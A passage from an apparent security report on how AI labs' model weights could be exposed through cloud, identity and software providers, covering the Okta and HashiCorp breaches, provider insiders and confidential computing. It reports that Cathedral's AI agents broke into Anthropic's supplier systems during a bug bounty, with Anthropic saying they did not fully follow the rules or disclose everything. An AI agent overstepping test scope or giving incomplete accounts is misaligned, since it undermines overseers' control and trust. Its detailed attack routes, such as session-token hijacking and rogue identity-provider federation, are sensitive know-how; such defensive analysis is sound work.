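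The actor-token flaw that Mollema found in July 2025 is the best outside evidence about the wider programme, and it is unfavourable. Paul Robichaux points out in Practical 365 that the service behind those tokens had officially retired in 2018, yet the flaw survived more than a year and a half of the initiative until an outsider found it. Microsoft replied that it had sped up existing plans to remove the old technology. The flaw suggests that Microsoft's reforms reached its older systems late. It isn't evidence that the new key storage fails, because it didn't involve a stolen key.

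### Keys that sign software

Companies also use signing keys to prove that a program comes from them. HashiCorp makes Terraform, which sets up cloud machines and permissions from a written description, and Vault, which stores passwords and keys. A lab that uses Terraform to manage its cloud has to give the program extensive rights. A malicious version signed with a stolen key could use those rights to copy disks that hold checkpoints, as an intruder in the control plane could.

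On 5 December 2026 someone used two of HashiCorp's automated accounts to add malicious code to 12 of its source code repositories. The code ran on the systems that build and test HashiCorp's software and stole credentials from at least six of the repositories, according to Aikido's *Stolen HashiCorp release keys put Terraform and Vault users at risk*. Aikido, which sells protection against such attacks, believes the thief got HashiCorp's release keys and signing service credentials. Aikido had found no malicious release by 7 December.

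HashiCorp is investigating what it calls suspicious activity in its software production systems and has restricted new releases, as Libnanews' *HashiCorp limite ses nouvelles versions après une activité suspecte* (2026) reports. HashiCorp can cancel stolen credentials for its signing service on its own, but if a thief has the signing key, every customer who checks signatures needs to stop trusting that key.

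HashiCorp publishes a list of its programs' checksums and signs the list instead of signing the programs directly. A customer checks the signature, calculates the checksum of the downloaded file and compares it with the one on the list. A thief with the signing key could sign a list containing a malicious file's checksum, and that file would pass the customer's check.

Unlike a forged login token, which a thief can present directly to a service, a forged release is useless until customers install it. The thief needs a way to distribute it, and the other stolen credentials may have provided one. Aikido's list includes access to the store for finished software and to the registry from which Terraform downloads its plug-ins.

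Software keys also tend to last much longer than login keys. HashiCorp replaced its release key in 2021 after a breach at Codecov, whose testing tool it used, according to HashiCorp's *HCSEC-2021-12* (2021). The new key was due to expire in April 2026, but HashiCorp extended it to March 2030, according to *HCSEC-2026-03* (2026). Under that plan, HashiCorp would have used one key for almost nine years.

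HashiCorp had practical reasons for this. Customers keep copies of the public key on their own machines, and changing it can break their systems. HashiCorp has reported errors in Terraform and in an installation tool after one such change. In January 2023 it replaced its key for Linux packages as a precaution after a breach at CircleCI, a supplier. HashiCorp had to sign the packages again, and customers had to fetch the new key. It revoked the old key 91 days after replacing it. In the Storm-0558 case, Outlook Web Access rejected the stolen key within about a day of Microsoft's discovery, because Microsoft controlled both the key and the service that trusted it.

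Some of the Board's countermeasures therefore work much better for logins than for software:

| Countermeasure | What it limits for login keys | Does it carry over to software keys? |
|---|---|---|
| Separate keys for each customer | Customers covered | No, because customers download the same file; separate keys for each product would help |
| Shared checking code | Customers covered | Partly, if customers run the check at all |
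| Automatic rotation | Time | Poorly, because customers must fetch each new key and still need to check old releases |
| Isolated storage | Chance of theft | Yes, but an intruder in the build system may still get a malicious file signed |
| Records of issued tokens | Whether a signature is enough | Yes, as a public list of genuine releases |
| Bound tokens | Whether a copied token is enough | No, because a release has to work for anyone who downloads it |
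| Links between tokens and logins | Time before detection | Partly; a vendor can link each release to the source code it came from |
| Hidden markers | Time before detection | Barely, because attackers can study the genuine releases |

Records may work better for software than for logins. Customers install a program far less often than they log in, so the extra lookup adds little work. Sigstore, an open-source project, runs a public list where software makers can record their signatures. If customers accept only releases on such a list, a thief has to record the forgery where the real maker can see it. This fails if nobody at the company watches the list. A forgery made through the company's own signing service would also look genuine on the list until someone compared it with the planned releases.

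In the meantime, customers can protect themselves by pinning, which means setting their systems to install only a version they already trust. Nunciato's *What the HashiCorp CI incident means for Pulumi users* (2026) recommends this to users of Terraform's plug-ins who are customers of Pulumi, a HashiCorp rival. If a lab pins the checksum as well as the version, a thief with the release key can't substitute another file. But the lab also stops receiving security fixes until it changes the pin, so it has to judge when HashiCorp's new releases are safe again.

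## Identity providers and the Okta support-system breaches

In autumn 2023 an intruder took over the login sessions of five Okta customers with working session tokens from files that customers had sent to Okta's support desk. The intruder did not steal a signing key or break into Okta's login service.

### What an identity provider can do in a customer's systems

Okta sells single sign-on, which lets an employee log in once and then open the company's email, chat, source code and other applications. If an AI lab also uses it for its cloud accounts, the same login gives access to the cloud control plane and, through it, to the disks that hold model checkpoints.

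The lab appoints a few of its employees as Okta administrators. They can create users, reset passwords, replace a lost hardware key and decide which applications each person may open. They can also connect a second identity provider and have Okta accept its logins, which is useful if, for example, the lab buys a company with its own login system.

An intruder with an administrator's session can misuse this last feature by connecting an identity provider they control, creating an account there in a senior engineer's name and logging in through it. Okta then issues a genuine token for the engineer, so the intruder never needs the engineer's password or hardware key. The internal *Security Incident report* (2023) from the password-manager company 1Password describes a known hacking campaign that worked this way.

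### Why the support desk had working tokens

To diagnose a problem with a web page, support staff often ask the customer for a HAR (HTTP Archive) file, a recording of what the browser sent to and received from the website. The browser sends the user's session token with every request, so the recording normally contains the token. Anyone who copies the token into another browser can continue the session, usually without a password or a hardware key. 1Password's security team confirmed this by making a new recording and using its contents to repeat the intruder's actions.

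David Bradbury, Okta's chief security officer, stressed in *Tracking Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support System* that the support system was separate from the login service, which was unaffected. That separation protected Okta's signing keys and user database, but not the tokens that customers had copied into the support system. The login service accepted those tokens because they were genuine.

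### How the intruder got in and stayed in

In *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System*, Bradbury traces the breach to a service account, an account meant for programs instead of people, which could view and update customers' support cases. An Okta employee had signed in to a personal Google profile in Chrome on a work laptop, and the service account's username and password were saved in that Google account. Okta thinks an attacker most likely got them by compromising the Google account or one of the employee's personal devices, but hasn't established which.

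A service account usually can't have a second login check, because no person is there to respond to it. But Dan Goodin of Ars Technica, quoted in KrebsOnSecurity (2023), argues that Okta should have limited the network addresses that could use the account and changed its credentials regularly. Either measure could have made the saved password useless to an attacker.

The intruder had access from 28 September to 17 October and opened files belonging to 134 customers, less than 1% of Okta's total. Some were HAR files containing session tokens, which the intruder used to hijack five customers' sessions.

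Okta investigated for 14 days without noticing the downloads, because it was looking for the wrong kind of log entry. If someone opens a file from within a support case, the system records an event linked to that file. The intruder had gone directly to a tab that lists all files, which produces a different event with a different record number. On 13 October BeyondTrust, one of the affected customers, gave Okta a network address that the intruder had used. Okta found the service account on 16 October by searching for that address, and disabled the account the next day.

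The attacks continued after Okta locked the intruder out. On 17 October Okta also cancelled the tokens in the files it knew the intruder had opened, but its copy of the logs lacked the last hours of the intruder's access. It discovered the gap on 18 October, found more downloaded files on 19 October and cancelled the tokens in those too. Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, detected an attack on 18 October that used a token from Okta, so the token was probably in one of the files Okta had missed.

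### What the customers saw

1Password was the first to notice, when a member of its IT team received an email on 29 September about a report they had not requested, listing the company's Okta administrators. The employee had recently sent Okta a HAR file over hotel Wi-Fi. An intruder had used the session in that file to change and activate a connection that let people log in to 1Password's Okta account through Google, and had then requested the report. 1Password removed the connection, so the intruder's attempt to log in through it on 2 October failed.

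1Password then looked for the cause in the wrong place. Okta's logs seemed to show that nobody at Okta had opened the HAR file until after the attack. To check that the logs would have recorded a download, 1Password's staff downloaded the file from the support case themselves, and an entry appeared. But their test used the route that Okta was already searching for, not the one the intruder had taken. That left malware on the employee's laptop as 1Password's leading theory, although a scan had found nothing. Okta's security team also thought at first that 1Password had probably fallen for phishing or malware.

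The intruder attacked BeyondTrust, which sells tools for protecting accounts, on 2 October 2023, within 30 minutes of an administrator uploading a HAR file that an Okta support agent had asked for. BeyondTrust let administrators into Okta's management website only from company devices, so the intruder couldn't get in that way. But that rule didn't cover Okta's API, the interface through which programs send commands. The intruder used the API to create an account called "svc_network_backup", a name similar to those of BeyondTrust's real service accounts. BeyondTrust's monitoring raised an alert, and staff disabled the account before anyone could use it (BeyondTrust, 2023).

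BeyondTrust was quicker than 1Password to suspect Okta. Its administrator logged in with a hardware key, which ruled out a fake login page as the source of the token. The investigators also found nothing wrong with the administrator's devices, so the HAR file was the obvious remaining lead. BeyondTrust told Okta of its concerns the same day, asked it to involve its security team on 3 October and presented the evidence in calls on 11 and 13 October. Okta confirmed the breach on 19 October.

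By 2 October, Okta had reports from two customers whose administrators' sessions had been stolen shortly after they sent Okta HAR files. A third customer reported suspicious activity on 12 October. Only Okta could see that the victims had all recently used its support desk, but it treated the first report as a problem at 1Password.

Cloudflare found its intruder more than 24 hours before Okta warned it, according to a company statement in The Record. Cloudflare complained that Okta had left the intruder in Okta's systems for over two weeks after BeyondTrust's report, and urged Okta to "take any report of compromise seriously". In *How Cloudflare mitigated yet another Okta compromise*, Zaman, Ferreira and colleagues write that the attack didn't affect customers' information or systems.

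*Five Lessons Learned From Okta's Support Site Breach* (Sanabria, 2024) quotes Cloudflare as crediting its hardware keys with stopping the attack. A stolen session lets an intruder skip the login, but BeyondTrust's account suggests how a key could still help. When BeyondTrust's intruder tried to open the main Okta dashboard, from which employees reach their other applications, Okta treated this as a new login and required a second check. 1Password's intruder also failed to open the dashboard. A hardware key can therefore keep an intruder from moving on to email or source code, though it probably can't prevent the theft of a session.

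Companies that don't sell security might have done worse. At least three of the five victims were security companies. They had strict rules for administrators, and their staff took a strange alert seriously. A frontier lab may be as careful, but an attacker would have faced fewer obstacles at a company using Okta's default settings, which didn't require administrators to use a company device.

### Whether customers could have kept their tokens out

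Okta's documentation told customers to remove sensitive data from HAR files before sending them. A customer that fully followed this advice would not have sent Okta its session token, so by a strict reading of the test for inherited risk, the hijackings were partly the customers' fault.

There are still good reasons to put most of the risk on Okta. It asked for the files and could have removed the tokens on arrival, as Sanabria recommends. At least three companies that specialise in security sent a live token to the support desk, which suggests the advice to customers was easy to miss or hard to follow. Okta could also have made the tokens less useful to an attacker. After the breach, it introduced a form of token binding that forces administrators to log in again if their network changes, but at first customers had to switch it on.

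A lab's staff can avoid this loss by stripping the tokens from the recording with a free tool, or by logging out as soon as they have made it, which normally ends the session. Shortening sessions is less reliable, because the intruder at BeyondTrust needed less than half an hour.

On 29 November Okta disclosed that the intruder had also taken the names and email addresses of nearly all users of its customer support system. For about 3% of them, the stolen records also included details such as a phone number or job role. Among customers of the affected products, the theft spared only those in two environments for US government work, which had a separate support system. Many of the people on the list were Okta administrators, and KrebsOnSecurity reports that about 6% of Okta's customers, or more than 1,000, still let administrators log in without multi-factor authentication. A spy interested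 in an AI lab could use the list to choose which employees to target with a fake login page.

### The January 2022 breach and the changing counts

Intruders had gotten in through Okta's support desk once before. In January 2022, someone got access to the computer of a support engineer who worked for an outside contractor. Okta noticed an attempt to take over the engineer's account, suspended the account and alerted the contractor. The public learned of the incident on 22 March, when screenshots from the engineer's computer appeared online.

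Okta's first description was too reassuring. After the hacking group LAPSUS$ took credit for the January event, Bradbury called it an "unsuccessful attempt" in *Official Okta Statement on LAPSUS$ Claims* (2022) and told customers they didn't need to do anything. A day later, Okta estimated that the intruder could have reached the data of up to 366 customers over five days. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software developers, recounts that Okta concluded in April that the number was two.

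The figure of 366 was an upper limit, so the lower final count doesn't mean that Okta had been careless. But each of those customers had to decide in March whether to reset passwords and search its logs, before anyone could tell it whether it was one of the two in the final count. In 2023 Okta instead understated the impact at first. In its October advisory, it told customers it hadn't contacted that there was "no impact" on their Okta accounts or support tickets. The number of customers with stolen files stayed at 134, but almost every customer turned out to have had contact details stolen.

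After a breach at its identity provider, a lab should act on the worst case the provider can't rule out, even though this will often waste work. Waiting for Okta's final count of affected customers would have taken a month in 2022 and almost six weeks in 2023.

### Cloudflare's second intrusion

On 23 November 2023 Cloudflare detected an intruder on the Atlassian server it used for internal documents and tracking work. The intruder had used credentials stolen in the October Okta breach, according to TechRadar's *Cloudflare hacked* (2024). Cloud Security Alliance's *Cloudflare Hacked Following Okta Compromise* lists work tickets, wiki pages and source code among the exposed data. Cloudflare had failed to replace one access token and the credentials of three service accounts after the Okta breach because it wrongly believed they were unused.

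Cloudflare inherited the original leak from Okta, but it was responsible for the risk that led to the November intrusion. It had known since 18 October that the intruder had stolen credentials through Okta, and it could have cancelled every credential that might have leaked. Cloudflare says the intruder began probing its systems on 14 November, which means the company had almost four weeks to cancel them.

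The risk from the four credentials that Cloudflare failed to replace wasn't inherited, because Cloudflare, unlike Okta, could cancel passwords for its Atlassian server. However, even a perfect company would have needed a few days to replace its credentials, so the loss would still have counted as inherited if the intruder had used the four on 19 October. Cloudflare arguably had so many credentials to replace that hardly any company would have found them all, which is a fair reason not to judge it harshly.

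*Okta Support System incident and 1Password* (Canahuati, 2023) reports that 1Password knew on 29 September that it had an intruder but did not confirm until 20 October that the breach had come from Okta. Until then, Okta's logs had led the company to suspect an employee's laptop. If 1Password had sent another HAR file in early October and lost a second session, that loss would have been mostly inherited. A customer's reasonable options after a breach depend on what the provider tells it, and Okta had unintentionally misled 1Password about the source.

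### Cathedral's route into Anthropic

Labs also connect their systems to many smaller suppliers. In October 2026 Cathedral, a security startup founded by former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency, revealed that its AI agents had got into some of Anthropic's internal systems while testing them under the lab's bug bounty programme. The agents exploited flaws in other companies' business software, which Anthropic used for work such as sales and administration.

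Cathedral's draft report says that the agents reached meeting transcripts, salary and job-offer details, and Slack messages about advanced models. Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had accessed a limited part of its sales, human resources and IT systems. These contained some business contact details of customers and partners, and basic user account records, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese report based on the Washington Post's story. Anthropic said that the researchers hadn't reached customers' conversations with Claude, its AI systems' code or any model weights.

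Anthropic also said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it had cut off access the same day (Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*). It switched off the affected software until the suppliers confirmed a fix, and found no sign that anyone else had used the flaws.

The companies agree on the general route but not on how to judge it:

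| Point of dispute | Cathedral | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | The agents found a way in within 12 hours | Cathedral first spent days failing to break into Anthropic's own software |
| Importance | Weaknesses in ordinary business software can endanger the most advanced companies | Cathedral exaggerated the implications for national security |
| Conduct | It kept its access to data to the minimum | It didn't fully follow the programme's rules or disclose everything it had done |

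The two statements about difficulty can both be true if Cathedral counted only the run that succeeded. If so, they suggest that Anthropic's own software was harder to break into than its suppliers'. On the other points, each company had a reason to favour its own version. Cathedral sells security to companies and the US government, and Anthropic submitted its prospectus to investors on 26 October, the day the story appeared. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) notes that nobody has independently settled the dispute.

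Alex Stamos, the chief information security officer of the coding company Cognition, reviewed the report for the Washington Post and thought the researchers had found a significant problem. He said that applications that connect to a company's systems are a risk everywhere, but that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

His view fits the test for inherited risk fairly well. The suppliers had to repair their software, so at least some of the flaws were theirs, and Anthropic inherited the risk that someone would exploit them. But a customer usually decides what a connected application may read. A sales tool might need a list of customers but not the company's chat messages, and if Anthropic gave such a tool more access than it needed, Anthropic was responsible for the extra loss. The published accounts don't describe the applications' permissions, so outsiders can't tell how much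 of the loss each side was responsible for.

Anthropic's statement that the weights stayed out of reach is credible, and Cathedral hasn't claimed otherwise, but this isn't strong evidence that a hostile intruder would have got no further. Cathedral's researchers say they limited what they opened, and Anthropic cut off their access. A spy could have searched the Slack messages for passwords, or used the meeting transcripts to identify engineers with access to the checkpoints and send them convincing phishing emails.

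Cathedral notified the suppliers but, for security reasons, hasn't named them publicly. Other labs that use the same software therefore have to rely on the suppliers to tell them whether they were exposed before the repair.

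## Insiders at the provider

Some of a provider's staff can reach a lab's data without breaking in, because their jobs require access to it. A provider insider is an employee or contractor of the provider who has physical or logical access (access through software) to systems that hold the lab's assets. The lab doesn't choose these people and rarely knows who they are.

### What an insider can reach

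A technician with physical access can remove a disk, connect a device to a server or swap a part. A stolen encrypted disk is nearly useless without its key, so the greater danger is to a running server, which normally has the weights unencrypted in memory. Confidential computing is meant to make that memory harder to read, even for someone with physical access.

A provider employee with administrator access to hosts can log in to the server that runs the lab's virtual machines. On an ordinary server, the employee can then read those machines' memory through the hypervisor. An outsider would need a guest-to-host escape to do the same.

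Support tools let staff access a customer's account to solve a problem, for example by opening an uploaded file or resetting a password. They usually reveal less than a host login does, but far more people use them. Some of those people work for outside contractors. In Okta's 2022 breach, intruders gained access to the computer of an engineer who worked for one.

A manager with none of these permissions may still have the authority to tell an engineer to copy a customer's disk, or to tell a team to release a changed version of the hypervisor. A rule that two people must approve each access doesn't help much if both report to that manager.

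### Whom the insider is acting for

Logs and the threat of prison help deter lone employees from stealing out of greed or curiosity, but they don't deter everyone. In May 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase disclosed that criminals had bribed overseas support agents to copy customers' personal details. Its monitoring had caught some of the agents in earlier months, but Coinbase realised they were part of a single campaign only after the criminals demanded $20 million.

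Logging may deter an employee less if they work for a state, because the state can offer them refuge. US prosecutors accuse a Twitter engineer of looking up the data of more than 6,000 users for Saudi Arabia in 2015. He flew there the day after Twitter confronted him. In 2022 a jury convicted a former colleague of his of acting as a Saudi agent.

Sometimes the provider itself decides to search a customer's data. In 2012 Microsoft's lawyers approved searching a blogger's Hotmail account without a court order to find out which employee had leaked Windows code to him. After criticism in 2014, Microsoft promised to refer such cases to the police instead. Access logs don't prevent this kind of search, because the people who would read them work for the company that ordered it. A customer has to rely on its contract and on the provider's fear of losing business.

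A legal order can force a provider to act against its customer, and such orders often require secrecy. In 2013 a US court ordered Lavabit, a small email service, to hand over the private key that protected the connections of all its roughly 400,000 customers, although the FBI was investigating only one of them. The owner closed the service and at first could not legally explain why.

The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, requires American providers to comply with valid orders for data they control, even if they store it abroad. For an American lab, this adds little to what the government could demand from the lab directly. But the lab could contest a direct order in court, and it may never find out about a secret order to its host. Renting machines in another country also exposes the lab to orders that country's government gives to the local operator.

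### Microsoft's digital escorts

Engineers in China helped maintain the US Defense Department's cloud systems for nearly a decade, according to the ProPublica investigation *A Little-Known Microsoft Program Could Expose the Defense Department to Chinese Hackers* (Dudley and Burke, 2025). The department requires people who handle its sensitive data to be US citizens or permanent residents, so Microsoft hired "digital escorts", Americans with security clearances, to act as intermediaries between the engineers and the systems.

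An engineer would briefly describe a job, such as updating a firewall, and send the commands for it. The escort then pasted them into the government's cloud. The data there was unclassified but included material that directly supports military operations. Some escorts were former soldiers with little coding experience who earned barely more than the minimum wage. One of them told ProPublica, "We're trusting that what they're doing isn't malicious, but we really can't tell."

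Microsoft argued that its global staff had "no direct access to customer data or customer systems", which was literally true because only the escorts logged in. But if an escort can't understand a command, whoever wrote it has nearly the same power as an administrator. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, said that an escort would have no idea if a script called "fix_servers.sh" did something malicious.

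Pradeep Nair, a former Microsoft vice president who helped develop the escort idea, said that audit logs and other controls kept the remaining risk "minimal". Logs could have helped investigators after an attack, but they would have been less useful for stopping one, because someone with more expertise than the escorts would have had to read them in time.

Management chose the arrangement, which created a risk that some of the engineers might work for a state. Jeremy Daum, a specialist in Chinese law at Yale, told ProPublica that Chinese citizens and companies could hardly resist a direct request from the security forces. Intelligence officers could also have taken the jobs. ProPublica reported an opportunity for spying and sabotage but did not report a known theft.

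Microsoft said it had described the escorts to the government. However, the security plan it submitted to the Defense Department in 2025 did not mention foreign engineers or its operations in China, according to a copy ProPublica obtained. Former senior Pentagon officials hadn't heard of the programme. Microsoft also used China-based staff, with escorts, on a cloud that served parts of the Justice, Treasury and Commerce departments.

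Within days of the practice becoming public, Microsoft stopped using China-based engineers for the Defense Department and indicated that it would do the same for its other government customers. In September 2025 the Pentagon required escorts to be technically qualified in the systems they supervise. Providers must now also log each command and identify both the escort and the person escorted, including their country of origin, as ProPublica reported. A law signed in December 2025 bars people in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from direct or indirect access to the Pentagon's cloud systems.

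The Pentagon also opened an investigation into whether the engineers had compromised national security, and ordered an outside audit of the escort programme. When ProPublica asked in December about the status of both, the Pentagon didn't answer, so the lack of a known theft is only mildly reassuring.

AI labs gain little from these reforms, because the new rules protect the Defense Department and not commercial customers. The other large providers' assurances are similarly narrow. Amazon told ProPublica that it doesn't use personnel in China "to support federal contracts", and Oracle limited its answer to US federal customers. Google's reply was about sensitive systems in its public-sector business. These statements don't show that the companies use staff in China on labs' machines, but a lab that wants the same promise has to get it in its own contract. A lab could also fail to notice what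 it has agreed to, as the Defense Department did for years despite being a much larger customer than most labs.

### Linwei Ding and Google

Google software engineer Linwei Ding stole more than two thousand pages of confidential documents about the company's AI computers. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he uploaded them to his personal Google Cloud account, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. During this time he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and began founding another. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

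In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts in August because prosecutors hadn't proved that Ding knew or intended that his theft would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). Chhabria wrote in his ruling that the evidence only suggested that by late 2023 Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government" (quoted in MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026).

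Ding had faced up to ten years in prison on each remaining count. On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). By October, Ding was appealing and the State Department had sanctioned his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). A penalty this light may not deter an employee who expects to build a company on stolen trade secrets.

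Ding stole from his employer, so his case doesn't show that cloud staff steal from AI labs. The documents described Google's own chips, networking hardware and the software that coordinates them. There is no sign that he took a cloud customer's data or any model's weights. On the evidence that remained after the judge's ruling, he acted alone to further his own business, and he misused access to internal documents, not to customers' machines. The theft could still affect customers indirectly, because detailed designs of a provider's hardware might help an attacker find weaknesses in it.

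Google noticed the copying and reported it, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*, but Ding was still an employee in December 2023, about 19 months after the first uploads. According to the 2024 indictment, he pasted text into a notes application on his work laptop and converted the notes to PDF files, which helped him avoid immediate detection. Google was protecting its own documents on its own network and had access to every log, whereas a lab trying to catch a thief on its cloud provider's staff would have much less information.

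### Why no theft of weights is publicly known

No public case shows a provider's staff stealing a customer's model weights. Weights did leak in January 2024, when a model from the French lab Mistral appeared online, but Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access. People noticed the leak because anyone could download the model and compare its answers with Mistral's. A spy or competitor would keep a stolen copy private, so outsiders couldn't make that comparison.

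If an insider at the provider stole a lab's data, the lab would depend mainly on the provider to notice. An administrator can read a server's memory from the host without leaving an entry in the lab's activity log. Copying a terabyte over the network takes time and creates traffic, but the provider keeps most of the traffic records. A technician could instead carry the data out of the building on a disk. Even if the provider caught the thief, it might tell only the lab, and both companies would have commercial reasons not to publicise the theft.

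If providers notice half of such thefts and a quarter of those they notice become public, each theft has a one-in-eight chance of becoming known. The chance that five independent thefts would all stay secret is then about 51%, and for twenty it is about 7%. The detection and disclosure rates are guesses, but under them the lack of a public case is decent evidence against frequent theft and almost no evidence against a few successful thefts.

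Thefts should also be rare because a technician at a large cloud usually doesn't know which of many thousands of servers hold a particular model, and because encrypted disks rule out the easiest method of stealing one. The first reason doesn't apply at sites reserved for one lab, such as those Theseus Infrastructure is to operate for Anthropic, because everyone who works there will know whose machines they are.

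### What the providers' safeguards cover

The three largest clouds limit their own staff in different ways:

| Safeguard | Physical access | Administrator access to hosts | Support tools | Authority to order others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's Nitro design | Partly, by encrypting storage | Yes, because there is no login | Yes, for tools that maintain the host | No |
| Google's access logs and key-access justifications | No, except that a stolen disk stays encrypted | Partly; staff access leaves a log entry, and the customer can refuse the key | Yes, in the same way | Partly, if Google reports its reasons honestly |
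| Microsoft's Customer Lockbox | No | Partly, when a support case requires the access | Yes, with exceptions | No |

Amazon went furthest by removing the administrator's login from Nitro, the hardware and software beneath every virtual machine it has launched since early 2018. Staff who maintain a server can only send it commands from a fixed set, none of which gives them customers' data. Each command requires a token that expires quickly and covers only certain machines, and quotas limit how many machines one person can affect in a given period. Amazon admits that these restrictions prevent its engineers from investigating some rare faults on the affected server, so they have to reproduce them on separate test hardware.

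Amazon hired the security company NCC Group to review this design. *Affirmations sur les API et la sécurité d'AWS Nitro System* (Redford and Kuan, 2023) found that the design fully supported all seven of Amazon's claims, including that no employee can log in to a host or put code on it directly. It also found no emergency procedure for bypassing the protections. Such procedures are a common weakness in systems of this kind.

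The consultants who reviewed Nitro mostly interviewed its engineers and read Amazon's documents. They did no hands-on testing and couldn't confirm that Amazon had built what the documents described. AWS has since written that third parties have "independently validated" its approach, which is fair only if "approach" means the design.

The review also left out the hypervisor, the Nitro cards and the physical security of the data centres. It didn't assess the services that control virtual machines in general, so it is weak evidence about an insider who orders a snapshot through the control plane. Amazon says its staff can't read encrypted disks. That claim doesn't apply if a lab leaves a disk unencrypted, and the lab is then largely responsible for the risk.

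Redford and Kuan gave no assurance about later changes to Nitro's technology or policy, whether voluntary or forced. No single employee can add a login to Nitro, but Amazon could write, test and sign a version that has one if its management decided to or a legal order required it. It isn't clear whether a US court could issue such an order. In 2016 a judge ordered Apple to write software that would weaken the protection on an iPhone, but the FBI got into the phone another way before higher courts could decide whether the order was lawful.

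In 2023, Amazon added a binding commitment to its service terms that its personnel have no technical means of reading customers' content on Nitro machines (AWS, 2023). If this turned out to be false, a lab could sue, but a lawsuit couldn't undo a theft of its weights.

Google lets some of its staff access customers' data. Its Access Transparency logs show customers when an employee accessed their content and why. The logs omit any access that the law forbids Google to disclose, so customers may not find out about access made under a secret order.

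Google's Key Access Justifications lets a customer refuse access in advance. Google sends a reason with each request to use the customer's encryption key, such as a support case or a legal demand. If the customer keeps the key on a device outside Google's cloud, it can program that device to reject requests that give certain reasons. This is a strong control over stored checkpoints, but it is weaker during a training run, because the customer has already released the key and the weights are in the server's memory. Google's own systems also supply the reason, so dishonest managers at Google could send a false one.

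NCC Group says it spent ten person-days in 2024 reviewing how one type of confidential disk in Google's cloud protects its encryption key. The review didn't cover whether Google's access logs are complete. Google and Microsoft also hire auditors for standard security certifications, but customers can usually read the detailed reports only under a confidentiality agreement.

Under Microsoft's Customer Lockbox, if a support engineer needs to see a customer's data to resolve a case, the customer gets a request and can refuse it. Microsoft's documentation lists exceptions for emergencies such as a major outage, for engineers who come across data while repairing the underlying platform, and for legal demands. Lockbox would be a serious obstacle for a lone support agent, but it would have helped much less with the escorts' situation, in which the person with permission to act couldn't judge what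 the commands did.

Federal reviewers complained in late 2024 that Microsoft lacked detailed security documentation for GCC High, one of its government clouds, according to *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft’s Cloud Was “a Pile of Shit”* (Dudley and Burke, 2026). Microsoft had tried for years to explain how it protects sensitive data moving between servers, without fully succeeding. The government approved the product anyway, relying partly on outside assessors whom Microsoft had hired, the same conflict of interest as in Amazon's review. The complaint wasn't about Lockbox, but if federal reviewers couldn't get a full explanation, a lab probably shouldn't expect one either.

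## Confidential computing as protection against the provider

The safeguards that Amazon, Google and Microsoft apply to their own staff work only if the provider runs them honestly. Confidential computing is meant to remove the need to trust the provider. The processor isolates a running workload and encrypts its memory, so someone who controls the server should see only encrypted data there. The hardware also produces an attestation, a report of the machine's code and settings, and a lab can withhold its weights from any machine whose report does not match what the lab expects.

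### Loading a model onto a machine the lab doesn't trust

Suppose a lab wants to run a model on a rented server with an NVIDIA GPU. It stores the weights in the provider's cloud in encrypted form and keeps the decryption key on its own key server, outside that cloud. Loading the model then goes roughly like this:

1. The server's processor starts a confidential virtual machine, using a feature that Intel calls TDX and AMD calls SEV-SNP. It creates a new key to encrypt that machine's memory and never gives the key to the hypervisor.
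2. The GPU restarts in confidential mode. It runs only firmware with NVIDIA's signature, agrees on secret keys with NVIDIA's driver inside the virtual machine, and blocks the rest of the server from its memory.
3. The lab's key server sends a random number. The processor and the GPU each sign a report containing that number, which shows that the report is new. The reports also list hashes, short fingerprints of the firmware, the settings and the software that the virtual machine started with.
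4. The key server checks the signatures and compares the hashes with a list that the lab has approved. If everything matches, it sends the decryption key in a form that only this virtual machine can open.
5. The virtual machine decrypts the weights in its protected memory and encrypts them again with the keys it shares with the GPU. It puts the result in an ordinary part of the server's memory, from which the GPU fetches and decrypts it.

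Most of the break-ins described so far would yield much less on a server set up this way. An attacker who escaped from a neighbouring virtual machine, as Terra's researchers did at DigitalOcean, would get the lab's memory only in encrypted form. An intruder in the control plane could still order a snapshot of the disk, but couldn't read it without the key. If the intruder changed the software the machine starts with, the software's hash would change and the key server wouldn't release the key. Confidential computing doesn't prevent the provider from switching the machine off.

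A lab that does this relies less on the provider but has to trust several other parties. Intel or AMD designs the processor, writes its firmware and certifies the keys that sign its attestations. NVIDIA does the same for the GPU, and also runs the online services that verifiers use to check which certificates it has revoked and which hashes belong to genuine firmware (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025, *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*). A lab can check the attestations itself or leave that to an attestation service, but a dishonest service could approve a false one. If the provider runs the service, the lab is again trusting the provider to vouch for its own systems.

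The lab also has to trust the software inside the virtual machine, because a flaw in the operating system, NVIDIA's driver or the program that serves the model could expose the weights. Anyone who can edit the key server's list of approved hashes can add the hash of their own software, and the server will then release keys to a machine running it. An intruder who forged a login for an engineer with that access could do the same without attacking the hardware.

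The chipmakers' protections have also had many flaws that a hostile administrator could exploit without physical access to the server. A timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk lists several. In 2023, CacheWarp became the first software attack to defeat SEV-SNP's protection against tampering. In 2024, HyperTheft recovered model weights by observing patterns in encrypted memory. In February 2025, Google reported a weakness in how AMD processors check signatures on microcode, their lowest-level software, that let attackers load a malicious version.

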